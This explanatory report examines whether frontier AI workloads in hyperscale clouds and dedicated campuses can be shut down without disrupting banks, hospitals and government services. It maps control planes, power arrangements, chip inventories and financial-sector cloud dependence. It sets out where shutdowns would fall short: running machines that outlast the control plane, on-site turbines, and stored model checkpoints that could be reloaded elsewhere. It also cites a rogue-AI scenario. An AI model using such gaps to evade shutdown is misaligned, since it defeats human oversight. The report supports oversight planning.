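# Can frontier AI computing be shut off without shutting off essential services in the same cloud?

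## How cloud data centres host AI and other computing

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A hospital, bank or tax office using the cloud pays a provider for processing, storage and software, and the provider runs the machines. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. They also run frontier AI, the most capable current models, both for their own products and for outside developers who rent the machines.

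The same companies host AI and other computing, partly in the same buildings and under the same management software. A government or company that wanted to stop a dangerous model fast would therefore need to know what else would stop with it. A selective shutdown halts chosen AI workloads while essential services on the same provider keep running. Essential services are those whose loss quickly harms the public, mainly banking and payments, health care, logistics and government. How far a selective shutdown is possible depends on which equipment and software AI and other computing share.

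### Regions, zones and halls

A region is a group of data centres in one area that the provider runs as a unit and offers under one name, such as us-east-1, the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Regions contain availability zones. The whitepaper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) defines a zone as one or more separate data centres with their own power and networking, up to about 100 kilometres from the region's other zones. Zones do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS plans for each to draw on its own substations, so a fire or power cut in one should leave the rest running. According to TechChannel's *Understanding availability zones*, AWS has 123 zones in 39 regions.

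Microsoft's cloud, Azure, follows much the same scheme, though some of its regions have no zones. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* explains that Azure numbers zones separately for each customer subscription, so the same physical zone may be zone 2 for a hospital and zone 3 for an AI developer. Customers can look up their own mapping, but an outsider can't use the zone numbers to work out which customers share a building. Google Cloud likewise describes its regions and zones as logical abstractions of the underlying physical equipment.

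The data hall is the next level below the zone. It is a room of server racks inside a data centre, usually with its own power feeds and cooling. The three companies' architecture documents do not describe any level below the zone. This omission matters because AI machines and ordinary servers are most likely to be separated at the level of the hall.

### From a request to a running machine

Providers divide their software and machines into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the software that creates, changes, moves and stops computing resources and controls who may do so. The data plane is the machines and networks that do the customers' work once the control plane has set it up. For example, suppose a hospital wants a new database for patient records, an AI developer wants machines to run a model, and both choose the same AWS region.

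Before the hospital or the developer gets a machine, both their requests go to the same identity system, which checks who is asking and what they may do. AWS carries out these checks separately in each region, but the software that creates users and changes permissions for all its ordinary commercial regions runs in us-east-1. Microsoft's equivalent, Entra ID, belongs to no region. Microsoft's *Describe Azure physical infrastructure* lists it among Azure's global services, along with the naming system.

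Next, the control plane finds a physical machine with enough spare capacity. AWS runs a separate control plane for this in each zone, and a regional layer receives requests and passes them to the zones. If the hospital and the developer are in the same zone, they share its scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines. Otherwise, they share only the regional layer. The hospital typically gets part of an ordinary server, and the developer gets a set of machines with AI chips.

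The control plane then connects each machine to the network, prepares a storage volume, issues credentials and applies the security rules that control incoming traffic. The two customers use different chips, but they can share the storage service and the region's network.

The machines also need names that other computers can find. The domain name system (DNS) translates these names into network addresses. When the hospital creates its database through AWS's managed database service, AWS must create a DNS record, and the control plane for those records is again in us-east-1, even if the database is in Frankfurt or Tokyo. The developer will probably put a load balancer in front of the model to spread requests over many machines, and a new load balancer also needs a DNS record created through that control plane.

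AI and other workloads share some systems that customers cannot see. After an outage in December 2021, AWS (2021) reported that it runs monitoring, internal DNS, authorization and parts of the software that launches machines on an internal network, separate from the main network where customers' applications run. Zones do not protect against failures at this level because, as the analyst firm theCUBE Research noted after an AWS outage, they isolate power, network and hardware faults but share regional control systems, DNS and identity.

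The AWS whitepaper describes the launch of a machine in general and never mentions accelerators, the chips built for AI calculation. It is fairly safe to infer that the same sequence applies to AI machines, since AWS rents them out through the same service as ordinary ones, EC2. Google's public list of zones is more explicit, showing accelerator machines and ordinary ones as types within a single product, Compute Engine.

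Once the database and the model are running, both depend much less on the control plane. AWS calls this static stability. A running machine doesn't need the control plane to stay up or to reboot. Without the control plane, DNS still answers queries and the identity system still checks existing users. Capital One, a bank that uses AWS, concludes in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* that the control plane for machines can fail or be shut off without affecting machines already running.

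AWS built this in to protect customers from outages, but it means that the model would keep answering requests if the control plane were disabled. The hospital, meanwhile, would be unable to replace a failed machine or add a new one. Stopping a chosen machine requires an instruction to the control plane, so anyone who wants to use software to stop only the AI needs the shared control plane to be working.

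### How accelerators differ from ordinary servers

The main kinds of accelerator are the graphics processing unit (GPU), sold mostly by Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). They use far more power per unit of space than ordinary server processors. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives power figures of about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1,360 kilowatts per row for Fairwater, the company's new AI data centre design.

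Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Amazon says its data halls have traditionally drawn in outside air, passed it through the racks and pushed it out again. Air cannot adequately cool the densest AI racks, so operators pipe liquid to plates that sit directly on the chips. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reports that such racks need cooling and power equipment that only the newest data centres have, and Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) calls converting an air-cooled site extremely complex and costly. Equinix sells space in ready-made AI facilities, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

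Accelerators also have their own network. In Microsoft's design, up to 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* also describes 800-gigabit-per-second links between racks. A hospital database does not need this back-end network. Cutting it would in principle break up a large AI job without affecting ordinary servers, although the AI machines would still be on and could still work in smaller groups.

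Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports from interviews with more than three dozen power specialists that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can power up and down together within milliseconds. At some sites, these swings in power demand have cracked turbines and worn out batteries within months or even weeks, so few operators would want a hospital's database on the same power feed.

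These differences give operators good reason to put accelerators in separate halls, even on a site that also serves ordinary customers, but it is harder to establish how consistently they do so. AWS offers liquid cooling for AI processors in both new and existing data centres, and Data Center Frontier's *AWS Unveils AI Data Center Designs Supporting 6X Increase in Density* reports that the design supports liquid-cooled and air-cooled equipment in the same facility. That equipment could be in separate halls or share a single hall. If mixed halls are common, cutting power to a whole hall would be much less selective than the engineering differences suggest.

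### Training and inference

AI computing is either training, which produces or improves a model, or inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A large training job uses many accelerators together and periodically saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint. If someone stops the job, the developer loses the work since the last checkpoint but can resume later. Inference serves users who are waiting for results, and these may include hospitals or banks whose own software calls the model. Stopping AI itself would therefore harm essential services mostly by interrupting inference.

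Training and inference can share the same buildings. Google recommends its specialised AI zones for both large training jobs and real-time inference, and Microsoft designed Fairwater so that it can move different AI workloads around the same pool of machines. Cutting power to such a site stops both, so an operator who wants to stop training but keep inference running has to do it in software.

### Dedicated campuses and shared sites

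A dedicated AI campus is built for AI computing and hosts few or no ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta are examples. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that a traditional data centre runs millions of separate applications for many customers, while an AI site works with other sites on one enormous job. Turning off a dedicated campus should do little harm to other users. It might also achieve less than expected, because the job can extend over several campuses, and Microsoft has built a separate long-distance fibre network to connect them. The campuses also connect to the rest of Azure, so only their buildings and AI traffic are separate from the wider cloud platform.

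On a shared site, accelerators and ordinary cloud services run in the same data centre or zone. The clearest public evidence of this is Google's list of zones. In us-central1-b, in Iowa, and us-east4-b, in Virginia, customers can rent A3, A4 and A4X machines, which carry powerful Nvidia accelerators, as well as the ordinary machines a company might use to run its payroll. The list does not show whether the two are in the same building, because a zone may include several. Microsoft's and AWS's documents on zones do not mention accelerators, so they do not show whether accelerators and ordinary services share a zone.

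Google's AI zones are an intermediate arrangement. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes them as places with large numbers of accelerators, physically separate from the region's standard zones. One in Lincoln, Nebraska, belongs to the Iowa region, and another in Austin belongs to the Dallas region. Google limits the creation of machines without accelerators in these zones and advises customers to keep other work elsewhere. Because the zones are at separate locations, it looks as if someone could switch one off by itself.

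The software is less separate. Each AI zone shares its schedule of software updates, and sometimes infrastructure, with a standard zone called its parent. Google warns that a fault in the parent can spread to the AI zone, and tells customers not to use the two as backups for each other. It does not discuss faults spreading from the AI zone to the parent, which is the risk that matters when shutting off only the AI zone.

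AI and ordinary computing can also share storage. Google Cloud's *AI zones*, a guide for users of its storage service, recommends keeping training data and checkpoints in the region's standard zones, with only a fast working copy beside the accelerators. For a customer who follows this advice, cutting power to the AI zone would stop the calculation but leave the saved model intact in storage that also serves ordinary customers. The developer, or anyone else with access, could then load it onto accelerators elsewhere.

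### The layers at which computing can be stopped

Someone could therefore intervene at several levels, from a single web address to a high-voltage line. The law determines whether a government can order an operator to act at any of them. The providers' documents cover accounts and machines fairly well but do not specify who may cut the power to a hall, so the table's entries for halls, sites and grid connections are inferences from the building designs above.

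| Layer | Who operates the switch | What else is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's interface (the address to which other programs send requests) | The model's developer, or the cloud company if it sells access to the model | Every product that calls the model, including any in a hospital or bank. The machines stay on and training continues |
| Customer account | The cloud provider, through its identity and account systems | Everything the customer keeps under that account, such as websites, databases and stored files. Other customers' accounts continue |
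| Machine or cluster | The customer or the provider, through the control plane | Other jobs on the same machines, for example inference beside training |
| Hall's power | The site's operator; in a colocation facility, where several firms rent space for their own machines, usually the building's owner | Everything on the same feed: storage, network equipment, and ordinary servers if the hall is mixed |
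| Whole site | The same operator or owner | Every customer in the building. Those with enough spare capacity in other zones continue |
| Grid connection | The electricity utility or grid operator | Everything on the connection. Halls with generators and batteries keep running for a time |

Cloud providers already separate customers by account, so closing accounts looks like the neatest way to shut off AI computing, but accounts divide computing by customer rather than by purpose. An AI developer's account may hold its payroll and safety monitoring as well as its models, and a cloud company's own models may not be in a customer account at all. At AWS, the software for closing an account also runs in us-east-1, in Virginia, so a fault there could delay the closure of an account whose machines are on another continent.

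At the other end of the table, cutting the grid connection may be a more selective way to stop AI computing than it looks. Ordinary cloud halls have generators and batteries to keep them running through a power cut. Microsoft left the usual generators and backup power supplies out of the design for the GPUs at its Atlanta site because it considered the local grid reliable enough. Cutting the grid supply there should stop the accelerators almost at once, while an ordinary hall on the same line would switch to its generators. However, this applies to only one design, and other AI campuses produce their own power. Suddenly removing a load of that size could also disturb the grid, which is already strained by the swings that Malik describes.

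How much a whole-site shutdown disrupts other customers depends heavily on how they have prepared. AWS gives the example of an application that needs six machines across three zones. To survive the loss of any one zone without launching new machines, the customer must run nine, three in each zone, and pay for 50 per cent more capacity than it normally uses. Microsoft tells customers that zones will protect their data if someone cuts the power to a site, but keeping the service running requires separate arrangements. A customer that has placed a machine in a single Azure zone must itself arrange to move it to another. If the customer has not chosen a zone, Azure may put the machine in any of them, so a hospital could have a machine in the site being shut down without having chosen that site.

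## Where frontier AI chips are installed

How much AI computing a selective shutdown could reach depends on what share of the world's AI chips is in dedicated campuses rather than shared sites. Companies publish little of this information. Most public estimates come from one research organisation, Epoch AI, which keeps separate inventories of AI data centres, the companies that own AI chips and the developers that use them.

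### Counting sites from above

Epoch AI finds large sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then studies them using satellite images and local permits. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and calculate how much electricity would produce that heat. This gives the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware.

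If a company has disclosed how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI prefers to estimate the site's power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip. More often it has to estimate the number of chips from the site's power, assuming that they are the kind the owner was buying a quarter earlier. It states the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same theoretical peak speed.

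By late 2026 Epoch AI had counted 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring their total capacity to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The sites' average draw is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. The five largest sites have about a quarter of the IT power, and the other 91 average a little over 120 megawatts each.

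Power estimates for individual sites are rough. Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site listed at 900 megawatts could easily have 650 or 1,250. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size.

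The gaps in coverage are a bigger problem for planning a selective shutdown. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The directory mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and can miss those under 100 megawatts. AWS's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside, is also hard to assess, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Buildings that house accelerators in a shared region may well look the same from a satellite, since they are ordinary cloud data centres.

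The directory also counts only the AI chips at a site, so it can show that a campus holds 200 megawatts of accelerators but not whether the same campus stores hospital records.

### Counting chips by owner and by user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by taking chip makers' sales revenue and dividing the chips among buyers using earnings calls, analysts' estimates and media reports. This method includes chips in buildings that no satellite analyst has found, but it does not show where they are. Chips may also take weeks or months to start operating after delivery. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

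Epoch AI's count of AI chip sales passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Together, these chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone had about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its share was its own TPUs.

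A few companies could therefore reach most of the world's accelerators through their own management software. However, not all of that 71 per cent of AI computing runs in the same clouds as bank and hospital systems. Meta has no cloud division, and the others divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is quite unsure even how these uses rank by size.

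Ownership also reveals little about who is using a chip. When OpenAI rents machines from Microsoft, the inventory credits them to Microsoft. Epoch AI therefore began a separate count of users, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes. It relies on developers' statements about power where these exist, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own site data. Its median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

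| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these come to about 6.1 million, or roughly 40 per cent of the 15 million in the sales count. The comparison is loose, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the remainder runs smaller developers' models or systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. An order to stop every accelerator would stop these too, so a government worried about one frontier model would want a narrower order.

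The three inventories partly depend on one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI uses its ownership data to guess which chips are in a building, and its site data to help estimate what developers use.

Company disclosures provide a partial outside check on satellite evidence. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that its customer had six of the eight buildings at Abilene, totaling 618 megawatts. That matches an earlier figure of 103 megawatts per building from Crusoe, the site's developer. Satellite images sometimes provide a check on company claims too. When xAI's Colossus 2 opened in January 2026, Elon Musk spoke of a gigawatt, but the cooling equipment visible from above was enough for only about 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

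### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026. The table also includes details from Epoch AI's pages on the individual sites.

| Site | IT power now | Planned | Owner of the chips | Users | Generation at or near the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (part of Project Rainier) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, 2028 | Amazon | Anthropic | Backup generators |
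| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW, 2027 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Gas turbines across the state border; batteries |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | Gas power plant |
| Fairwater, near Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 636 MW | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | None for the GPUs |
| Fairwater, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW, 2028 | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Backup generators |

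New Carlisle's first place in power is uncertain because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts two buildings as running based only on a rule of thumb. Without them, the site has 910 megawatts, less than Colossus 2. It already has less computing capacity, with about 818,000 H100-equivalents against Colossus 2's 1.1 million, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less calculation per megawatt than the newer Nvidia chips in Memphis.

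The site is also only one part of Project Rainier, the computing that Amazon provides for Anthropic. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Rainier extends over Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. A 228-megawatt site in Mississippi is probably part of it, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* labels Anthropic's use of that site "speculative". Anyone who wanted to stop all of Anthropic's work on Rainier would have to ask Amazon which buildings to close.

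To get Colossus 2 running quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just over the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The local utility has since connected the campus to the grid. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, quotes Musk as expecting almost a gigawatt from the connection, a figure the utility has not confirmed. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has agreed to remove 69 temporary turbines but will keep 41 permanent ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). Skidmore gives those 41 a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Cutting the grid connection might therefore not stop Colossus 2 unless the turbines in Mississippi were also shut down.

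Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records a gas power plant and a large substation at the Abilene site. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. So OpenAI can stop its own jobs and Oracle can presumably stop the machines, but a third company may control the power to the building. The Fairwater site near Atlanta has a similar arrangement. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* says that the data centre company QTS built it and that Microsoft is the tenant. Two more buildings are under construction on that campus, and Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will occupy them.

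The two Fairwater sites would probably respond differently to a power cut. Microsoft built the Atlanta site without backup generation for its GPUs, but satellite images in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* show backup generators beside the first Wisconsin building. Cutting grid power to both sites might therefore stop the Atlanta GPUs and leave the Wisconsin ones running, even though the two sites can work on the same job.

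All five sites are probably dedicated campuses in the sense that matters here. Epoch AI does not name an ordinary cloud customer at any of them, but its inventory leaves out other computing, so it can't prove that they are dedicated. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds some support for Atlanta, describing the site as built for frontier models instead of a mixture of cloud work. The software may not be separate from the ordinary cloud even at a dedicated campus, since Amazon describes Rainier as a cluster within EC2, AWS's general rental service.

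A campus used only for AI may still serve several companies. Closing Colossus 2 to stop one of SpaceXAI's models would also interrupt Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists OpenAI, Mistral AI and xAI as customers of Microsoft's Fairwater network.

Tenants can also change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to get the site's more than 220,000 GPUs within the month. By summer, a shutdown plan from April that listed Colossus 1 under xAI would have cut off Anthropic's computing instead.

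### Training campuses and inference regions

Training and inference are only partly divided between dedicated campuses and shared cloud regions. The largest training jobs need more closely connected accelerators than an ordinary region is likely to have, but the campuses also do a great deal of inference. Closing them to halt work on new models could therefore also interrupt people who use existing ones.

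Albergotti reported in October 2025 that most of Rainier's chips were running inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those jobs during the day, when more people were using Claude, its AI model. If that is still the pattern, closing New Carlisle at noon would mostly interrupt Claude's users, while closing it at night would interrupt more training. According to ServerNews, SpaceXAI plans to separate training and inference more clearly in two additions to Colossus 2 in Southaven, with accelerators for training in a former police and fire training centre and accelerators for inference in a former tinned-meat warehouse.

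Inference also seems to be a major use of OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company used about half of its computing for inference and half for research and development, which includes training.

Inference reaches the shared regions through the cloud companies' own model services. Amazon sells access to models through Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Foundry. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers' clouds all host models from outside developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also host open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for others to run. A bank, hospital or government department can call a model from the same region where it keeps its ordinary databases.

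A model may not run in the region where a customer calls it, because a provider can forward requests to accelerators elsewhere. Switching off the accelerators in one region might therefore leave its customers' AI tools working, while closing a distant campus might disable those tools. Epoch AI's inventories do not record how many regions serve a given model or how many accelerators each region reserves for it, so they do not provide enough data to calculate what share of inference runs alongside essential services.

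### Why running a model takes less computing than training it

Training a model means passing an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Producing one token of an answer takes about two. Training takes only about three times as much computation per token, so most of the difference in total computation between training a model and producing an answer comes from the number of tokens.

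Take an invented model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A single 140-kilowatt rack at Fairwater has more than 14 terabytes of memory that its GPUs can share, according to Microsoft. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model needs one terabyte, so it fits in the rack with plenty of room for the conversations in progress. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the Atlanta site, such a rack is about as fast as 170 H100s, or 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even at that theoretical peak, the rack would need more than 11 years to train the model it can run today, while the whole Atlanta campus would need about 22 hours. Both would take longer in practice because real jobs run well below the peak.

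A developer therefore needs a campus to train such a model in a reasonable time, but anyone with a copy of the file and a suitable rack can run it. OpenAI's inference still uses about as much computing as its research and training because serving around a billion people requires running many copies at once. For a shutdown, both the total amount of computing and the size of the smallest installation that can run one copy matter.

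In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) also expect, without giving figures, that the sites that could run a dangerous system will be smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it. In their main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation facility. The original developer has no control over those machines. Such an installation could fall far below the roughly 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI starts tracking a site, so the facility might not be in any public inventory.

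### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company has 1,500 megawatts of AI accelerators (all numbers here are invented). One dedicated campus holds 900 megawatts. The other 600 megawatts are spread across 30 shared regions, 20 megawatts in each, alongside the ordinary servers used by banks, hospitals and government departments.

Closing the campus removes 900 of the 1,500 megawatts, or 60 per cent, without cutting power to any ordinary customer's machines, though a bank whose software calls a model on the campus would still be affected. The other 40 per cent is inside the shared regions. The company can shut it off only by stopping specific accounts or machines through the regions' control planes, or by cutting power to individual halls if those halls hold only accelerators.

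The number of running copies of a model that the closure would stop depends on how much of each site's power goes to inference. Suppose the regions do only inference and every copy needs the same power wherever it runs. If the campus also does only inference, closing it stops 60 per cent of the copies. If the campus uses 600 megawatts for training and 300 for inference, it accounts for 300 of the company's 900 megawatts of inference, so closing it stops a third of the copies. If the campus does only training, closing it stops no copies, even though it removes 60 per cent of the AI power.

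Differences between chips distort the figures further. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing per megawatt than New Carlisle. The company may also be able to restart some of the copies lost on the campus in the regions, once the files have loaded, if the regions have spare accelerators or it is willing to displace less urgent AI work.

Shutting down the campus and the accelerators in 29 of the 30 regions would remove almost 99 per cent of the company's AI power. The remaining region's 20 megawatts would still supply about 140 racks like those at Fairwater. At one copy per rack, they could run about 140 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The company also has to keep a hospital's records online in that region.

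## Which essential services run on the same providers

An AI shutdown could disrupt the hospital in that last region in two ways. Its record system may share buildings or management software with the accelerators, so a careless shutdown would take the records offline too, though more careful switching can prevent this. Its staff may also use software that calls an AI model, for example to draft doctors' notes, and they would lose that software even if the shutdown affected only AI.

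Most public records of dependence on cloud providers concern shared infrastructure. The most systematic ones come from financial regulators.

### Finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. The European Commission (2024) prescribes 15 templates for this register. A bank lists each contract, the services it covers and the bank functions that rely on them. Where a service supports an important function, the bank also records how easily it could replace the provider and whether losing the service would have a low, medium or high impact.

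The register also covers subcontractors. If a bank buys payment software from a small company that runs it on AWS, the register lists the small company at rank 1 and AWS at rank 2. A bank can therefore appear as dependent on a hyperscaler even if it has never signed a contract with one.

Three European authorities, including the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), used these registers to identify the providers that matter most to the whole financial system. They assessed each provider's systemic importance, its part in critical functions and how hard it would be to replace, then heard the providers' objections before deciding, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (ESMA, 2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The European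 Central Bank (ECB) reports that EU-level oversight of all 19 has been fully operational since January 2026.

Equinix and InterXion, which run colocation facilities, are also on the list. A bank can therefore depend on both the building's owner and the company that runs the cloud inside it. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, though the cloud companies that host their models are. The list gives only company names, not regions or addresses.

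*Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (ECB, 2025) has the best figures on the scale of the dependence, drawn from the outsourcing registers of the large banks that the ECB supervises. Nearly all of these banks had cloud contracts for critical functions at the end of 2023. They spent an average of about €57 million each on cloud services, 13.5 per cent more than in the previous analysis. Half of their total outsourcing budget went to just 30 providers.

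In the same registers, the banks classed 82 per cent of their outsourced critical functions as difficult or impossible to switch to another provider, and 95 per cent of those as difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. So about 78 per cent of the outsourced critical functions had no easy alternative of either kind. These percentages cover all critical outsourcing, not only cloud services, and the data are almost three years old.

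EU financial firms reported 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025, and about 29 per cent of them began with an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption, which is mildly reassuring. But firms designed their fallbacks for ordinary faults, and a deliberate shutdown might hit many firms at once and last longer.

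The United Kingdom has a similar regime with a shorter list. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority began overseeing them jointly on 13 July 2026. The law does not limit how many more the Treasury can add. According to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the oversight covers only systemic services for the financial sector, not the companies' wider operations. The regulators can therefore ask Microsoft how it would keep a bank's payments running, but they seem to have authority over accelerators in the same data centre only if those accelerators threaten the payments.

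British MPs have treated dependence on cloud companies and on AI companies as related but separate problems. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating critical cloud and AI providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but thought the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

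A British study by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that categorises cyber incidents, and Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, measures companies' exposure by cloud region. *UK firms face major cloud outage risk, report says* (Salivio, 2026) reports that British companies are most exposed in two AWS regions, Dublin and Northern Virginia. The study estimates that a 24-hour outage in Dublin would cost the companies using it £1 billion in revenue, and one in Northern Virginia £650 million, excluding losses further down the supply chain. These figures give a rough idea of the cost of stopping a region's AI by closing the whole region.

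Computer Weekly's *UK’s largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages* explains that only 11 per cent of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, but that the share is 64 per cent when weighted by revenue. The two shares differ because large companies are more likely to be dependent, and more than 80 per cent of the FTSE 100 are. Parametrix's *The Cost of Downtime* is using the revenue-weighted share when it says that more than 60 per cent of UK organisations are cloud-dependent.

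AWS rejects the modelling. It told Salivio that such outages have never occurred and that customers with critical work can easily move to another zone or region. Neither company is a neutral judge of how much would stop, because fear of outages benefits Parametrix and hurts AWS.

### Health records

A hospital's most important computer system is usually its electronic health record, which holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. Epic and Oracle Health are two of the largest suppliers in the United States, but knowing which one a hospital uses does not reveal which cloud, if any, the hospital depends on.

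Epic's software runs on at least two clouds. The University of Texas Medical Branch moved its Epic system from its own premises to Microsoft's Azure in August 2026 (UTMB, 2026). WellSpan, another American health system, moved Epic and nearly all its other technology to AWS, according to TechTarget's *Why health systems are moving IT infrastructure to the cloud in 2026*. *Ohio State Wexner Medical Center and Microsoft Ink 5-Year Partnership* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Ohio State's medical centre plans to move 80 per cent of its computing to Azure.

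Other hospitals have been more cautious. Seattle Children's put its more standardised systems on several clouds but kept its most specialised patient-care systems in its own data centres. Losing a cloud region could still cause serious inconvenience there, but the most specialised care would be less exposed than at WellSpan.

A hospital's choice of record software does not prove which cloud hosts it, even for Oracle Health, whose obvious host is Oracle's own cloud. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals and health systems moving to new EHR platforms* (2026) tracks these software choices across the United States, including HCA Healthcare's launch of Meditech's Expanse at 43 hospitals in January. Someone planning a shutdown would still have to ask each hospital or supplier where the software runs.

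The British study puts cloud dependence among large health companies at 91 per cent, the highest of any sector. The figure is weak evidence about public hospitals, because the health companies in the FTSE 100 mostly make drugs and medical devices.

Hospitals are moving to the cloud partly because of AI. WellSpan told TechTarget that it wanted a stronger foundation for AI, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia complained that storing data in its own buildings held back its work on AI and precision medicine. Hospitals that move for this reason are likely to depend on both the shared cloud and the AI models it offers.

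### Government and logistics

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' health record system is one of the clearer examples of a government service built on a hyperscale company's software. The department extended the Oracle Health system to four more facilities in June 2026, including medical centres in Cincinnati and Dayton, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Here too, the public knows who the supplier is but not which data centre runs the system. Procurement notices also tend to leave out the location because they exist to show who won a contract and for how much.

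Some government systems use the same supplier as commercial AI but are partly separate from it. AWS keeps its US government regions in a separate partition, a group of regions with its own identity system. Unlike agencies that use AWS's commercial regions, agencies that use the government regions don't depend on the identity software that serves commercial customers. An agency with an AWS contract could be using either kind of region.

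For logistics, the British study gives a figure of 76 per cent for large transport companies, the same as for finance. The category presumably includes passenger transport as well as freight. The figure also doesn't show whether a company would lose its lorry routing or only its payroll system in a shutdown.

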